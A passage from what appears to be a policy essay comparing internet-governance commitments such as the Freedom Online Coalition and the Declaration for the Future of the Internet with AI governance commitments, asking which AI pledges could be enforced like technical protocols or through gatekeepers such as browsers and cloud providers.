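Just Security's article predicts significant harm to the forum's work. Its author helped launch the forum and later served as its president, so he knew what American officials contributed but also had reason to value it highly. He wrote soon after the memorandum, before the consequences could appear. The effect on the forum's budget is still unclear. European governments, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fund similar work, but none has as many experts as the United States. Losing expertise could do more damage than losing dues, because the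 forum exists mainly to connect countries that need help with those that can provide it.

The same administration has shown much less interest in leaving technical bodies. According to Alais (2026), the United States stayed in the UN's telecommunications agency, although it withdrew from several of the agency's ad hoc groups in November 2025. In February 2026, two weeks after the letter to the Freedom Online Coalition, the NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, argued that the United States must lead in setting global network standards. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth Says U.S. Must Lead Global Network Standards to Protect Speech* (2026) reports that she wanted to stop foreign governments from building limits on speech into the internet's design. A country that leaves a standards body is still affected by its standards, so a government that dislikes the body's discussions has a reason to stay and influence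 them.

### Survival and influence on governments

The Freedom Online Coalition has so far survived the departure of the United States, but its record before 2026 raises doubts about how much it achieved. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the sixteenth year in a row, a period that covers the coalition's whole existence, including fourteen years of American membership. The decline might have been worse without the coalition, and the governments with the worst records never joined. The report also found strong improvements in places where repressive leaders had lost power, such as Bangladesh, which suggests that domestic politics matters far more than foreign pledges.

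The coalition's clearest influence may have been on the United States. Linzer and Bhatia, of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, describe how campaigners used the coalition to press American negotiators for stronger human rights protections in a UN treaty on cybercrime. The final text, which the UN adopted in December 2024, disappointed them, but they think Russia would otherwise have got more of what it wanted. If they are right, the coalition lost the government it had influenced most usefully when the United States left.

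Freedom House's findings also show a limit of self-enforcing rules. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded, then rearranged services so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. Russia made sure that approved websites would still work when it cut people off from the rest. Both governments still need the common protocols to run their networks. But the protocols only make computers compatible and don't give anyone a right to use the internet, so a government can follow them while violating every pledge about openness.

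The Declaration for the Future of the Internet shows that a text may achieve little on its own, even with American support. The Biden administration launched it in April 2022 with about 60 partners, including the EU. They promised, among other things, not to shut down the internet and to support the existing system for running it. The declaration has no secretariat, dues or reporting requirement.

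Signatories broke that promise while the United States still supported it. Senegal, one of the few African countries to sign, cut mobile internet access during political unrest in 2023 and again in February 2024. France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots in May 2024. A French court later found the block unlawful under French law, not under the declaration. Both countries remained signatories.

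The declaration also has no secretariat, which makes it hard to tell whether it has lasted since the United States changed course. The United States had no seat to give up, and there were no yearly reports that could lapse. Such a text can stop mattering without anyone deciding to end it. By contrast, the Freedom Online Coalition has a chair, minutes and a support unit, so outsiders can see that it still meets and count who signs its statements. The Hiroshima code would be as hard to observe as the declaration without the OECD's questionnaire.

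### Which AI commitments resemble protocols

AI commitments differ in what a company or country loses by abandoning them alone. The table compares the main ones with the internet cases.

| AI commitment | Closest internet case | What a member loses by dropping it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI system | Common names and numbers | Easy comparison with other countries' laws; its companies face extra legal work |
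| The Hiroshima reporting form | A protocol, though a weak one | Comparability with other companies, if anybody is comparing |
| Marks that identify AI-generated content | A protocol | Other companies' software may no longer read its marks |
| Sharing warnings about incidents | The Christchurch crisis procedures | Warnings from others, if they share only with contributors |
| Testing models before release | A human rights pledge | Little, unless a law or a customer requires the tests |
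| Holding back a dangerous model | A human rights pledge | Nothing, and it may gain a lead over competitors |

Even the commitments at the top of the table are less protected than the internet's protocols. A country that writes its own definition of AI creates extra legal work, but its companies can still sell models abroad. A developer that stops filling in the Hiroshima form keeps all its customers unless they ask for the report. Shared marks on AI-generated content come closer to a protocol, since a mark is useful only if other companies' software can detect it, so this part of the Hiroshima code may last.

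Pledges to restrain AI development have the least protection, because a developer that releases a model it had promised to withhold stays compatible with other systems. Like an internet shutdown, the breach harms other people more than whoever commits it. Such pledges need a law, a strong public reaction or partners willing to penalize a breach.

Common formats can also hide a lack of restraint. Iran uses the same protocols as Estonia, which Freedom House rates the freest country online. Likewise, two developers could use the same OECD definition and complete the same form even if only one of them tests its models carefully.

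Gatekeepers can sometimes make a rule about conduct work more like a protocol. Browsers warn users away from websites whose security certificates they don't trust. The companies that issue certificates follow common rules, and browser makers can stop accepting certificates from an issuer that breaks them. Google did this to Symantec in 2018 and announced the same step against Entrust in 2024 after repeated failures. Both decisions threatened the issuer's business and required no court or treaty.

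Cloud providers and large buyers could do something similar by refusing models from developers that skip safety tests. This would give a testing pledge some of the force of a protocol. However, the largest cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all develop AI models or have invested heavily in companies that do, so they would have to enforce the rule against themselves and their partners. The American government could also press them not to enforce it, as it reportedly pressed developers over British testing.
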